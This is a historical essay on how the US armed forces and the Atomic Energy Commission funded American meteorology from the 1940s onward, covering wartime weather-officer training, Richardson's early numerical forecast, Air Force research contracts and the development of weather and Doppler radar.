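# Cold War Military Patronage of Meteorology and Atmospheric Science

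## What were American meteorology and its patrons like around 1945?

From the 1940s to the early 1970s, the US armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that built and tested American nuclear weapons, paid for much of the country's atmospheric research. They funded the first computer weather forecasts, studies of storms, attempts to make rain, tracking of radioactive fallout and development of weather satellites. American meteorology was a small and poorly regarded subject before the Second World War, but it had become a large mathematical science by 1969, when Congress restricted what the Defense Department could spend on research.

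A patron of science pays for research and has its own use for the results. The armed forces were mission-driven patrons, meaning that their main task was not science. How far does such a patron set a young field's questions? Some historians think military money turned whole sciences away from what they would otherwise have studied. Herman (2022), a sociologist who took American weather forecasting as one of two case studies, argues that governments have considerable power over which topics scientists choose, but that their involvement does not slow the growth of knowledge and sometimes speeds it up. Both claims can be true, because a field can flourish on questions that someone else picked. The same issue now arises for AI safety research (work on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm), because AI companies and security agencies fund some of it.

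### Forecasting before the war

American weather forecasting began in the Army. In 1870 Congress told the Secretary of War to collect observations by telegraph and to warn of storms on the Great Lakes and the coasts. It chose the War Department, according to a short history by the National Weather Service, because "military discipline would probably secure the greatest promptness, regularity, and accuracy". A civilian Weather Bureau took over in 1891 as part of the Department of Agriculture. President Franklin Roosevelt moved it to the Department of Commerce in 1940 because airlines and pilots had become some of its most demanding users. The bureau became the National Weather Service in 1970.

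The Weather Bureau existed to serve farmers, shippers, railroads and the public, and research was a much lower priority. Ferng's (2010) review of *Weather by the Numbers* describes the Bureau of the early 1920s as an ineffective bureaucracy that relied on several thousand unpaid observers and dealt with matters such as fruit frost and the effect of heat on livestock shipments. Pay was so low that a recruiting notice from that decade was addressed to people who "don't care to be a millionaire".

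Forecasters worked from maps. Observers reported pressure, temperature, wind and cloud by telegraph, and after 1928 increasingly by teletype. Staff plotted the reports and drew lines through places of equal pressure to show the highs and lows. The forecaster then judged where these would move. *100 Years of Progress in Forecasting and NWP Applications* (Benjamin, Brown and colleagues, 2019) draws on an account of a working day in 1939 in which the most important technique was still simple extrapolation, which assumed that a storm would probably keep moving and deepening at the same rate. Forecasters also searched old maps for one that looked like the current map and checked what had happened next. They developed these skills by watching one region's weather for years, which is why the publisher's summary of *Weather by the Numbers* (Harper, 2008) calls the meteorology of the time "more art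 than science".

The best new ideas came from Norway, where the physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes led a group in Bergen from 1917. The group explained storms by the meeting of air masses, which are large bodies of air with fairly uniform temperature and moisture. Storms outside the tropics tend to grow along the boundaries between air masses, called fronts. This explanation gave forecasters a three-dimensional picture of a storm, but they could not yet use it to calculate a forecast.

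The British meteorologist Reginald Sutcliffe later called the techniques used to forecast the weather for the Normandy landings in June 1944 "virtually innocent of dynamical theory", meaning the physics of moving air. Three Allied teams in England disagreed sharply over when the wind and cloud in the Channel would ease. One, under the American Irving Krick, relied on past maps that resembled the current one, and dissented from the decision to postpone the invasion from June 5. Others reasoned mainly from the Norwegian model of weather fronts and from conditions in the upper air. The forecasters as a group were right to favor postponement and to expect that the weather on June 6 would be just good enough, but Benjamin and colleagues recount that they based the second forecast partly on a single surface observation from the northwest of Ireland.

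### Why the field stood so low

Kristine Harper, a historian who had been a Navy meteorologist for more than twenty years, gives four reasons why American meteorologists remained on the fringe of science before the war.

- They lacked rigor. Meteorology was largely descriptive, and physicists and mathematicians looked down on it.
- They lacked a place in the universities. European meteorologists had geophysical institutes, while most American colleges had no department for the subject at all.
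- They lacked patronage, from government or from private donors.
- The public thought of weather information as free, yet expected the Bureau to tailor it to every kind of user.

Harper argues that meteorology's shortages of university departments, mathematical rigor and money reinforced one another. Few students learned the mathematics that would have made the subject rigorous because there were few departments to teach it, and universities saw little reason to open departments in a subject that lacked rigor. Donors had few research groups to support, and the Weather Bureau had to spend what it got on services that people took for granted. Someone from outside would have to break the cycle, and funding was the obvious place to start because money could pay for both departments and mathematical training.

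Even before large-scale military patronage, the few academic meteorology programs in the United States owed a good deal to people who wanted to fly airplanes safely. Carl-Gustaf Rossby, a Swede who had spent time in Bergen, came to the Weather Bureau in the 1920s and met with hostility to the ideas of air masses and fronts. He also made an unauthorized forecast for a flight by Charles Lindbergh. A colleague quoted in the *University of Chicago Magazine* said he left "literally persona non grata". In 1928 he started a meteorology program in the Department of Aeronautical Engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A three-year grant from the Daniel Guggenheim Fund for the Promotion of Aeronautics paid for it, according to AIP's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Department of Meteorology records*. By 1940 the California Institute of Technology, New York University,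 the University of Chicago and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had programs too. The local aircraft industry helped attract Bjerknes's son Jacob to UCLA, according to *The Americanization of the Meteorology Profession in Latin America*.

*Modernization and Innovation in the Weather Bureau*, a conference paper, argues that historians have maligned the Bureau. The Norwegian methods won general acceptance abroad only around 1928, and they did not transfer easily to a continent with the Rocky Mountains to the west and the Gulf of Mexico to the south. The Bureau adopted them in the mid-1930s, under new leadership. This is a fair correction on timing, and it makes the delay look more like six or seven years than a generation. But the paper also concedes the Bureau's "obduracy" before 1934, and adopting someone else's charts is not the same as having a research program. The defense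 is weaker against Harper's main point, the lack of people and money for theory.

### Bjerknes's idea and Richardson's attempt

By 1945, a way to make forecasting rigorous had been in print for more than forty years. In 1901 Cleveland Abbe, who had been the American weather service's first chief meteorologist, proposed treating the weather as a problem in the physics of heat and fluids. Bjerknes set out the idea more explicitly in a seven-page paper in 1904. *Conceiving Meteorology as the exact science of the atmosphere* (Gramelsberger 2009) describes that paper as revolutionary but slow to be accepted.

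Bjerknes said that a rational forecast requires accurate knowledge of the current state of the atmosphere and of the laws by which one state develops into the next. He described the state at any point by its pressure, temperature, density, humidity and wind in three directions. These seven unknowns require seven equations. Newton's laws of motion supply three, one for each direction. The others express the conservation of mass, the relation between pressure, density and temperature in a gas, and the two laws of thermodynamics. Lynch (2007), in *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling*, points out that Bjerknes included the second law by mistake and needed an equation for the conservation of water instead. Nobody could solve this system exactly, so Bjerknes proposed to work forward graphically, drawing one set of charts from another a few hours at a time.

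Lewis Fry Richardson, an English Quaker and mathematician, tried to do it with arithmetic. He divided the atmosphere into columns, each about 200 kilometers from north to south and five layers deep, and replaced the equations with sums that he could do by hand. The principle is simple:

pressure later ≈ pressure now + (rate of change now × length of the time step)

The same goes for the other quantities. The new values are then the starting point for the next step. Richardson calculated a single six-hour step for two columns over central Europe, using observations from 1910. He did the work in France during the First World War, between shifts driving an ambulance, and published it in 1922.

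Richardson calculated that the surface pressure would rise by 145 hectopascals in six hours, about a seventh of the total air pressure at sea level. The actual pressure hardly changed. Lynch, in *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*, a chapter with the same title as Richardson's book, compares the mistake to watching a wave come in at a beach. Someone who sees the water rising at one meter per second, and assumes that this is the tide, will predict a rise of some 20 kilometers in six hours. The atmosphere also has fast waves, called gravity waves, which have little effect on the weather. The winds and pressures in Richardson's starting data were out of balance, which put large gravity waves into the calculation. He computed how fast they were changing the pressure at one moment, slightly under 0.7 pascals per second, and multiplied that rate by the 21,600 seconds in six hours.

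Lynch later repeated the calculation on a computer and got almost exactly Richardson's figure. After he smoothed the starting data to remove the fast waves, the predicted change fell to less than one hectopascal. The method was sound, but nobody could see that in 1922. Readers saw a wild error and an impossible amount of work, and hardly anyone followed him. NASA Earth Observatory's *Weather Forecasting Through the Ages* relates that Richardson estimated it would take 64,000 people, calculating in one room, to keep pace with the world's weather.

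Richardson was also an early example of a meteorologist who refused a military patron. He resigned from the British Meteorological Office because he was a pacifist and the Air Ministry, which also ran the Royal Air Force, had taken it over. Around 1926 he gave up meteorological research, distressed that others were using his work on turbulence for military purposes.

### The upper air

Forecasters could not meet Bjerknes's first condition, knowing the present state of the atmosphere, as long as most observations came from the ground. Storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts that extend through many kilometers of air, and high-altitude winds do much to steer them. Forecasters knew the upper air mattered, but they had trouble getting instruments into it and getting the readings back in time.

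The Weather Bureau tried using kites to carry instruments from about 1900, until they became a hazard to aircraft. In 1931 it began replacing them with airplanes, which were expensive and often could not fly in bad weather, when forecasters most wanted the data. Balloons could carry recording instruments much higher, but someone had to find the instruments after they came down, often days later.

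The radiosonde, a small package of instruments carried up by a balloon, solved this problem by measuring pressure, temperature and humidity as it rose and sending the readings to the ground by radio. French and Soviet scientists flew the first ones in 1929 and 1930, and by 1938 radiosondes had replaced airplanes for these measurements in the United States. During the war the Army Signal Corps developed a way to track the transmitter from the ground. Because the balloon drifts with the air, its path gives the wind at each height. By 1945 meteorologists had a practical way to take regular soundings through the depth of the atmosphere, but they still had no machine fast enough to do Richardson's calculations.

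### What the patrons needed

Relations between American scientists and soldiers were distant before 1940. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Military's Role in Stimulating Science and Technology* recounts that when the American Chemical Society offered its help in the First World War, the secretary of war replied that his department already had a chemist. The Second World War ended this indifference, and weather was one of the reasons.

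The Navy needed forecasts to launch and recover aircraft, refuel at sea, land troops on beaches and avoid storms. It had also learned the value of a good weather officer during the war. After a raid on Japanese-held islands in early 1942, an American carrier force came under air attack in clear skies. The weather officer on the carrier *Enterprise* found a cold front on his map, and the ships headed for it and escaped under its cloud and drizzle. In *Impertinent Questions with Kristine Harper* (2008), Harper said it was harder to forecast for the Navy than for farmers, because a bad Navy forecast "could kill people, not plants". In 1946 Congress set up the Office of Naval Research (ONR) to fund university science in fields of interest to the Navy.

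The Air Force, which separated from the Army in 1947, had a more direct interest. Its bombers flew at heights where regular measurements were still new, and crews had to know the wind along the route, the cloud over the target, and where they might meet ice or thunderstorms. Its Geophysics Research Directorate (GRD), part of the Air Force Cambridge Research Laboratories in Massachusetts, did its own research and paid universities to do more. The Army mostly needed to know about conditions closer to the ground. Wind and air density change the path of an artillery shell, and the air near the surface determines where smoke or poison gas will drift. The Signal Corps, which had run the first national weather service, still developed much of the Army's weather equipment.

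The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wanted to know where the air would carry radioactive material. The Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build the atomic bomb, had already faced this problem. In late 1943 it recruited the meteorologist Phil Church to run weather monitoring at Hanford, its plutonium production site in Washington State. Church stayed involved after the war, and in 1947, according to the University of Washington, he won approval for a new department of meteorology at the university. Bomb tests meant the AEC had to track radioactive material over a much larger area, since their debris could travel very far.

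All these patrons were interested in the upper air, faster forecasts and parts of the world where the Weather Bureau had no stations, but none was particularly interested in frost forecasts for fruit growers.

### The research contract

Military patrons usually funded research through contracts, which Vannevar Bush, an engineer who advised President Roosevelt, had used on a large scale during the war. Bush's National Defense Research Committee signed contracts with universities and companies, and by 1945 some 30,000 scientists and engineers were doing war work under these contracts. The Office of Naval Research adapted the arrangement to peacetime.

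Typically a professor wrote a proposal, often after discussing it with a scientific officer at the agency. If the agency liked the proposal, it signed a contract with the university. The agency paid for salaries, student assistants and equipment, and contributed to the university's overhead. In return the university promised to investigate a stated subject for a stated period and to send reports, but did not promise any particular finding. The professor stayed on campus, kept teaching and could normally publish, unless the work was secret. At the end of the period the agency could renew the contract or let it lapse.

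Both scientists and patrons influenced what research was done. The ideas usually came from the scientists, who knew what could be done, but the patron chose among them and decided what to renew. A professor with students to support would soon learn what the patron liked. The Office of Naval Research (ONR) interpreted the Navy's interests broadly and supported a good deal of basic science, but the Navy could withdraw that latitude.

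Some scientists disliked this dependence from the start and supported Bush's 1945 proposal for a civilian agency to fund research. Congress and President Harry Truman then argued for years over who should control the agency, and Truman vetoed one bill in 1947. The National Science Foundation was finally created in 1950, with $3.5 million to spend on all the sciences in its first full year. The Weather Bureau could not take the military's place as a patron because, like other agencies, it had to shrink after the war. The military services and the AEC were the only patrons with large sums to offer during the five years when American meteorologists were deciding what to do with radiosondes, new theory and the prospect of electronic computers.

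## What did the wartime training of weather officers do to the field?

When the military research contracts began, American meteorology already had many more trained people than before the war. Between 1940 and 1944, the Army's air arm paid five universities to train young men with some calculus and physics as weather officers. It wanted forecasters for its bases and bomber groups, and it trained more than it could use. The courses also helped the universities considerably, but they produced fewer scientists than one would expect from the number of people trained.

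### How the program grew

A survey in July 1940 found only 377 qualified forecasters in the country, according to *Weather Training in the AAF, 1937-1945* (Walters 1952), an Air Force historical study. (AAF stands for Army Air Forces, the air arm's name from 1941.) The Weather Bureau had 150 of them, the airlines 94, the Army 62, the Navy 46, and universities and other institutions 25. That month, the Army's combat air units had only one man whose specific job was weather officer.

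The Air Corps, the Army's air arm, had helped to create this shortage. Only pilots could study meteorology, custom favored men with at least four years of service, and no more than eight officers a year took the training. But in the summer of 1940, expecting a much larger air force, the Air Corps sent 20 men who had failed flight training but had the right education to a ten-week summer school at MIT to become instructors. Its weather section then proposed putting 30 recent college graduates through the universities' regular nine-month graduate course. General Henry Arnold, the head of the Air Corps, asked for 40. When he saw the survey, he asked why the plan did not cover the whole shortage, and the target rose to 150.

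The five universities were MIT, New York University, the University of Chicago, UCLA and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Walters reports that they had 116 cadets in class by October 1940 and that 112 of them finished the following June. *The AAF Weather Service*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces, puts the first class at almost 150, which looks more like the target than the enrollment.

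After Pearl Harbor the classes grew quickly. The universities took 440 cadets in March 1942 and another 400 in September. That autumn Army planners estimated they would need 10,000 weather officers by early 1945. About 1,750 cadets started at the five universities in January 1943, and the Army opened its own school in Grand Rapids, Michigan, which taught the same course.

### What the cadets learned

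Applicants needed differential and integral calculus and a thorough course in physics, preferably including heat and thermodynamics. The Army relaxed almost all its other requirements before these. It first asked for college graduates, then took men in their final year, and by October 1942 accepted men with two years of college. It also raised the age limit from 26 to 30.

Late in 1942 the Army's weather directorate wanted to cut the course from nine months to seven. Carl-Gustaf Rossby, who had left MIT and was now running Chicago's new Institute of Meteorology, resisted, and they settled on three terms of eleven weeks. Cadets spent about six hours a day in class and four in supervised study, six days a week, with an examination every week. An Army outline of the course, which Walters reprints, gives these as the largest subjects:

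| Subject | Hours |
|---|---|
| Drawing surface weather maps and forecasting from them | 511 |
| Upper-level charts, cross-sections and energy diagrams | 176 |
| Identifying and analyzing air masses | 112 |
| Observing, instruments, teletype and balloon tracking | 108 |
| Dynamic meteorology, the physics of moving air | 99 |
| Forecasting from one station's observations | 90 |
| World geography and climate | 75 |
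| Synoptic meteorology, classroom teaching on weather systems | 66 |

The hours cadets spent on each subject do not really support the claim that the wartime course made American meteorology mathematical. They spent five times as long on surface maps as on the theory of moving air, and much of what they practiced was a better-informed version of what forecasters had done in 1939. Students had learned most of the mathematics before they arrived, because the Army required calculus for admission.

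The same is true of the preparatory courses the Army set up when it began to run out of qualified applicants. In early 1943, 22 colleges and universities started teaching "premeteorology". The shorter version took six months and was for men who had been to college. The longer one took high school graduates through a year of mathematics, from college algebra to advanced calculus and vector analysis, to prepare them for dynamic meteorology. A committee of university professors, led by the Minnesota mathematician W. L. Hart, drew up the syllabus.

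MIT News describes the wartime students as learning to see the atmosphere as a global system driven by powerful high-altitude winds. The Army's inspectors were more critical, and reports from the field in early 1943 said that few of the new officers could analyze the upper air over the tropics and that many could not explain a forecast to a pilot or fill in a weather station's forms. The universities said they lacked the equipment and experienced staff to teach station work, so the Army had model weather stations installed at all five universities in the summer and fall of 1943. At New York University, each cadet periodically spent three six-hour days in the station, playing the roles of forecaster and observer.

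In the spring of 1944 the Army gave students and instructors the same short-range forecasting test that it gave its working forecasters. Three of the six schools beat the average field station. The Army's own school, which had moved to Chanute Field in Illinois, did best, ahead of the universities with famous professors. The ranking is rough because some universities did not have enough forms to test everyone, but it suggests that university-trained instructors could teach the course well almost anywhere.

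### Rossby and the Army

Time's *Man's Milieu* says the government put Rossby in charge of the training program, and he certainly did a lot to organize it. In October 1942 the five universities and the Army Air Forces formed the University Meteorological Committee, and Rossby chaired its executive subcommittee from an office in Chicago. The committee advertised in newspapers and on the radio, screened some 30,000 applications for the main and preparatory courses, and accepted about a third.

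But Rossby was not in charge for long, if he ever was. The committee assumed it controlled the academic side of the program. The general in command of the Army's technical training objected to outsiders controlling any of his courses, and in February 1943 the Army reduced the committee to an advisory role. In April Rossby complained to an adviser to the secretary of war that the country's leading meteorologists were doing basic teaching, while people with at most eight months of training made policy. Such a course, he wrote, "certainly is not sufficient to make a man a professional meteorologist". He was arguing for more influence, but his judgment carries weight because he had done the most to recruit the students.

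Both the professors and the Army shaped the syllabus. It was essentially the course that MIT had developed over the previous 15 years, but when the universities submitted outlines for the 33-week version, the weather directorate approved none of them and chose one by a colonel at Grand Rapids.

Rossby and the Army also disagreed about specialization. Rossby wanted the universities to concentrate on the weather of particular regions, as Chicago already did with the tropics. In October 1943 the Army's weather officers overruled him because they had decided that they needed people with a basic knowledge that applied anywhere in the world.

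The Army sometimes made very specific requests. In the summer of 1943 the Chemical Warfare Service requested about 125 officers with meteorological training. The schools picked cadets with chemistry degrees and excused them from theoretical classes to attend lectures on chemical warfare. At MIT they studied turbulence near the ground, which affects how gas spreads, instead of long-range forecasting. In this case the patron directly steered the training, though only for a small group and a short time.

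### How many people did it train?

*Air Force Geophysics* (Liebowitz, 1997) gives the usual totals of about 6,200 officers and 19,000 enlisted men. The official history gives the same figure for officers, and *A change of climate*, in University of Chicago Magazine, rounds it to 6,000. The number of officers is about 16 times the number of forecasters in the 1940 survey.

The Army trained more weather officers than it needed. The official history calls the Army's target a "gross overestimate". Planners had assumed that every squadron needed its own weather officer, but experience proved them wrong. In May 1943 General Barney Giles calculated that 4,500 officers would be enough through 1944. By then the classes were full and thousands more students were in the preparatory courses. The Army eventually assigned more than 1,800 of the 6,200 officers to other duties, which left about 4,400, close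 to Giles's figure.

The number of enlisted men trained is less certain. Walters counts fewer than 10,000 graduates of the Army's central courses for weather observers between 1939 and 1944. Liebowitz's 19,000 may also include men who learned on the job at weather stations or took separate courses as forecasters or radiosonde operators. Whichever figure is used, the enlisted men should not count toward the scientific workforce, because observers trained for 60 to 100 days, and over time the Army cut mathematics and physics from their course to make room for practical work.

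The preparatory students fared worst. About 5,100 were in class in spring 1943, and many never reached the main course. Of the 606 who finished the year-long version in March 1944, 266 went to train as aircrew and 227 as communications officers, while only 75 became weather observers. At Denison University in Ohio, someone wrote on a blackboard that both the day of the attack on Pearl Harbor and the day an Army board came to tell the students to choose something else would live in infamy.

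### After 1945

Several thousand forecasters had no obvious place in peacetime. UCAR's *Postwar pioneers* (2010), by the head of the consortium of universities that runs the National Center for Atmospheric Research, reports that private business employed almost no meteorologists in 1945 and that the Weather Bureau was shrinking. Some veterans stayed in uniform or found civilian jobs in the field, and the American Meteorological Society's *History of the AMS* reports that the society's membership grew substantially. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *In 'Toon with the Weather*, former military meteorologists became the first television weathermen and borrowed the cartoon style of the Army's training manuals. But given the jobs available, a large share of the 6,200 probably left meteorology.

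Yet in 1948, five years after the field had a surplus of meteorologists, a Defense Department survey found too few to meet military and civilian needs and recommended giving universities money to train more, as Liebowitz recounts. The likeliest explanation is Rossby's, that a wartime course could train a forecaster but research required several more years of study. The war had therefore produced many potential graduate students but comparatively few researchers.

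Several of those who stayed in the field became leading figures. Edward Lorenz was a graduate student in mathematics at Harvard before he took the MIT course and forecast for the Army Air Forces in the Pacific. He earned a doctorate in meteorology at MIT in 1948, and in 1963 he published a paper on how tiny differences in starting conditions can grow until a forecast is useless, which is now a founding text of chaos theory. Frederick Shuman, another Army weather officer, also earned a doctorate at MIT and later directed the government's computer forecasting center. David Atlas, who trained in both weather and radar, went on to lead the Air Force's research on weather radar. These men were exceptional, so their careers are weak evidence about the typical cadet, but there is reason to doubt that Lorenz would have become a meteorologist without the war.

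### Who was left out

Only about 100 of the officers were women. Joanne Simpson, an astrophysics student at Chicago, had taken a meteorology course to get her pilot's license. She went to see Rossby and, as she later told a NASA biographer, was in the program as a trainee teacher ten minutes later. She taught cadets while earning her master's degree. When she wanted to pursue a doctorate after the war, she heard that the subject was unsuitable for women because meteorologists worked at night and flew in airplanes. Rossby told her that clouds would be a good topic "for a little girl to study", because few people were interested in them. Simpson finished her doctorate in 1949 and became a chief scientist at NASA. Most of the women who had entered the field left when the men came back, according to Passport to Knowledge.

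The segregated Army had few openings for Black Americans. Charles Anderson served as a weather officer for the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black pilots who trained in Alabama, and in 1960 became the first Black American to earn a doctorate in meteorology. The calculus requirement probably kept out many others, since it favored people who could attend a good college before the war.

### What changed

Much of meteorology's growth in the 1940s would have happened without these courses. Airlines already employed a quarter of the country's forecasters in 1940, and all five universities had programs before the first cadets arrived. After the war, the GI Bill paid for veterans' education and filled departments in every subject. It is hard to say whether Chicago's institute was founded independently of the war. UChicago News quotes the physicist Arthur Compton defending it as an "essential part of the contribution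 we can make to the national defense", so the prospect of war was helping meteorologists before the Army paid for classes.

The historian Roger Turner attributes the change partly to the scientists themselves. In *Aviation, World War II, and the reformation of American meteorological culture* (2005), he argues that a small group on the edge of the profession used crises to win over powerful outsiders, and so replaced the Weather Bureau's descriptive meteorology with a physical and quantitative one. Rossby fits this description well, although the Army overruled him on several points he cared about.

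The training had some effects that general growth would not have produced, or not so quickly. Five departments that had taught differently now had similar syllabuses, exchanged instructors and shared ideas about teaching. They kept some of their best graduates as teachers. Professors and officers had also spent several years arguing over what a meteorologist should know, and some of them continued to work together. Joseph Kaplan, a UCLA physicist, had run the committee's recruiting board during the war. In the late 1940s he headed the panel that advised the Air Force on geophysics, and became a mentor to its new Geophysics Research Directorate as it was deciding which university research to fund.

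## What did Air Force and Navy research contracts buy?

The Geophysics Research Directorate (GRD) began with people who had worked on radar during the war. In September 1945 the Army Air Forces set out to recruit wartime specialists in electronics, radar and geophysics. MIT's Radiation Laboratory, which had developed much of America's wartime radar, was closing, as was a smaller laboratory at Harvard. Many of their staff moved into offices next door to MIT, and the Air Force divided them between GRD and an electronics directorate. GRD also took in atmospheric scientists from an Air Force laboratory in New Jersey. From 1949 the two directorates together were called the Air Force Cambridge Research Laboratories.

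A 1947 order had made the Air Force's equipment command responsible for research in "meteorology and related geophysical fields", and GRD interpreted that phrase broadly. Besides the weather, it studied the sun, the upper atmosphere, and how radio, sound and earthquake waves travel. In the 1950s it ran a large program on floating islands of Arctic ice, which aircraft might have needed as landing strips in a war with the Soviet Union. Until the mid-1950s it was also the Air Force's main funder of university geophysics.

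### How much money, and for whom

In 1950 the Weather Bureau had $90,000 for outside research, while GRD had research contracts worth about $5 million, or about 56 times as much. Liebowitz, the laboratory's own historian, made this comparison when the Air Force was cutting back its geophysics, so she had reason to show the laboratory at its best. But she took the Weather Bureau figure from an independent historian and the GRD figure from Defense Department records.

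The ratio overstates the Air Force's lead in meteorology, because the $5 million covered all of geophysics. *Air Force geophysical research* (1953), which GRD staff wrote for Physics Today, describes six laboratories. Only two, Atmospheric Analysis and Atmospheric Physics, had names that suggest ordinary weather. In December 1949 the Upper Air Laboratory's contracts came to almost $3.5 million. If that total was similar a year later, about $1.5 million remained for everything else. Even if all of that had gone to meteorology, the ratio would have been about 17 to 1, and the true figure must have been lower. Some of the money also went to companies that built instruments. Still, a university meteorologist looking for a research contract in 1950 would have done much better to try the Air Force before the Weather Bureau.

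By 1948 GRD had contracts in meteorology and atmospheric science with 13 institutions. Five were the universities that had trained the weather officers. The others were Columbia, Johns Hopkins, Penn State, Stanford, the universities of Alaska, Florida and New Mexico, and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where GRD and the Office of Naval Research (ONR) both supported the first computer forecasts. The contracts helped departments hire professors and support graduate students, some of whom got jobs in GRD's own laboratories. The contracts brought a lot of money to a small profession. The American Meteorological Society had fewer than 2,900 members at the end of the war, and many were forecasters with no interest in a research contract.

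GRD also paid for reference works that no single department would have bought. It hired the American Meteorological Society to produce *Meteorological Abstracts*, which began summarizing new research in 1950, and the *Compendium of Meteorology* (1951), a large survey of the field. The committee for the *Compendium* included university professors and Harry Wexler of the Weather Bureau. GRD, ONR, the Army Signal Corps, the Air Force's weather service and the Weather Bureau funded the *Glossary of Meteorology* (1959). Meteorologists anywhere could use these works, including those who never took military money.

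### Who chose the topics

In principle, the Defense Department's Research and Development Board coordinated military research. It tried to stop the services from paying twice for the same work, and one of its 16 technical committees dealt with geophysics. In 1948 the committee's deputy executive director, the climatologist Helmut Landsberg, argued for military spending on geophysics in a long pamphlet, *Geophysics and Warfare*. He described how the environment had affected recent wars, then explained how each branch of geophysics, from geology to the earth's magnetism, could help the military. Only an unclassified version from 1954 seems to survive.

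In his pamphlet, Landsberg, a scientist, told the military what it ought to want, which complicates the idea that officers handed scientists a list of questions. The committee also ran the 1948 survey that recommended paying universities to train more scientists, advice that served the profession's interests as well. Separate surveys of meteorology and oceanography reached the same conclusion, and money for new programs and buildings followed.

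The services then divided the subject according to where they fought. The Navy emphasized the oceans and the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper air that reflects radio signals. The Army paid for work on water and soils, and the Air Force put weather forecasting first. When the Norwegian meteorologist Sverre Petterssen left MIT to work for the Air Force, Time explained that a bomber fleet needed forecasts for places 5,000 miles away and 20 hours ahead. The Air Force was charting conditions over the whole Northern Hemisphere up to 20,000 feet and planned to go to 40,000. Theorists were also interested in the upper air, where researchers at the University of Chicago had found that short, fast-moving waves usually brought bad weather below.

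The board could not always settle which service should do what when their interests overlapped. In 1949 its panel on the atmosphere argued heatedly over which service should run upper-atmosphere research and reached no decision. GRD's plan for a solar observatory in New Mexico had a well-placed ally in Colonel Benjamin Holzman, who had worked to carry out the Air Force's postwar research plans and intervened at the board to protect the observatory plan.

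ONR and the Air Force both had civilian scientists review their programs, but they spent their money differently. ONR existed to fund research, mostly at universities, and in geophysics it favored oceanography most. It also enabled the Naval Research Laboratory, an older Navy institution, to add basic research on the ionosphere and the sun to its applied work. The Air Force's GRD had to build up its own laboratories while giving contracts to professors. Its staff could therefore judge proposals as fellow researchers, but they also had an incentive to favor outside work that helped their own.

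### Weather radar

The Air Force wanted to fly in all weather, so in December 1945 it started a program in Ohio to find out whether airborne radar could help pilots avoid dangerous storms. David Atlas, one of the three lieutenants in charge, came to GRD's predecessor in May 1948 to start a radar research group. Metcalf and Glover, two members of the group, tell its story in *The Fortieth Anniversary History of Weather Radar Research in the U.S. Air Force* (1989).

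Rain scatters part of a radar pulse back to the antenna. The delay gives the distance to the rain. The strength of the echo depends on how much rain there is, but it depends even more on the size of the drops. As long as the drops are much smaller than the radar's wavelength, the echo from each one grows with the sixth power of its diameter. A drop two millimeters wide returns 64 times as much energy as a one-millimeter drop but contains only eight times as much water. Measuring rainfall by radar therefore requires knowing something about the mix of drop sizes.

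Atlas's group worked on this problem with a war-surplus radar that pointed straight up, which they called the "clunker". GRD also gave a contract to McGill University in Montreal, where the Stormy Weather Group had grown out of a Canadian Army project. In 1953, the McGill work led to a standard paper on the statistics of radar echoes. In 1957, Atlas and his colleague Albert Chmela published diagrams that related echo strength, rainfall rate and drop size.

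The group also spent more than a decade studying echoes from clear air, which radar researchers called "angels". In 1953 it took the clunker to the Massachusetts coast and, as the sea breeze came in, found some angels where the air's effect on radio waves changed abruptly. Vernon Plank, a member of the group, still thought most angels came from insects and birds. He proposed comparing radars of different wavelengths, because small objects give much weaker echoes at long wavelengths, while echoes from turbulent air change far less.

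In 1964, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory stopped using several powerful radars at Wallops Island, Virginia, and Atlas secured them for research. In February 1966 his group made the first radar observation of the tropopause, the upper boundary of the layer in which most weather occurs, at a height of about 11 kilometers. A cloud beneath it gave strong echoes at the shorter wavelengths and none at 72 centimeters. Metcalf and Glover write that the Wallops Island work showed that most clear-air echoes came from turbulence, while Liebowitz says "many". The finding mattered to the Air Force because its jets could run into turbulence where pilots saw no cloud.

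Secrecy kept at least one good idea from spreading. In 1955 Atlas and Ralph Donaldson suggested identifying hail by comparing the echoes from horizontally vibrating radar waves with those from vertically vibrating ones. The Air Force classified their report for four years, and it remained obscure afterward. They were wrong about how large hail would look on radar, but the measurement was worth making. The National Research Council's *Weather Radar Technology Beyond NEXRAD* (2002) lists this kind of radar among the main recent developments.

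### From Massachusetts to a national network

A Doppler radar measures how fast rain is moving toward or away from the antenna, from the slight change in frequency of the returning wave. Atlas and Roger Lhermitte, a French engineer, worked out how to measure wind this way by tilting the antenna and turning it in a full circle. Rain carried by a steady wind approaches on one side and recedes on the other, so the measured speed rises and falls smoothly as the antenna turns. The size of this variation gives the wind speed, and the antenna's direction at the peak gives the wind direction. Repeating the calculation at different distances along the beam gives the wind at different heights. Atlas and Lhermitte produced the first such wind profile in May 1961.

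In August 1968 Donaldson used the same radar to find rotating winds inside a storm at Marblehead, Massachusetts. Meteorologists now call this rotation a mesocyclone, and it often forms before a tornado. A tornado is usually too narrow for radar to show clearly, but a mesocyclone is several kilometers wide.

*Path to NEXRAD*, by Brown and Lewis, gives the Air Force a less central role. (NEXRAD is the Next Generation Weather Radar, the national Doppler network.) Both authors worked at the National Severe Storms Laboratory, a civilian laboratory in Oklahoma, so they have a loyalty of their own. They point out that two Weather Bureau employees detected a Kansas tornado with a Doppler radar in 1958, three years before the Air Force's wind profile. The civilian storm program began after several aircraft accidents, including a 1959 crash that killed 31 people after lightning ignited an airliner's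 fuel tanks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) provided most of the money for the Oklahoma laboratory's Doppler work.

Even so, the Oklahoma laboratory depended heavily on what the military had already paid for. Its first director, Edwin Kessler, and Lhermitte, who started its Doppler program, had both worked in Atlas's group. Its first long-wavelength Doppler radar, which began operating in 1971, came from the Air Force's chain of Arctic warning stations. The laboratory mounted it on a surplus tower and tilted the antenna with a drive from an old flood-control gate.

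Air Force forecasters were slower than Air Force researchers to see the value of Doppler radar. In 1973 the service's weather forecasters and its Cambridge laboratory wrote a plan for new radars that barely mentioned Doppler. That May the Oklahoma Doppler radar recorded a distinctive pattern of winds in a storm at least 25 minutes before a tornado touched down at Union City. New electronics soon made it possible to compute and display winds during a storm. The Air Force group got some of this equipment through its work on missile tests, where it measured the rain and ice the missiles flew through.

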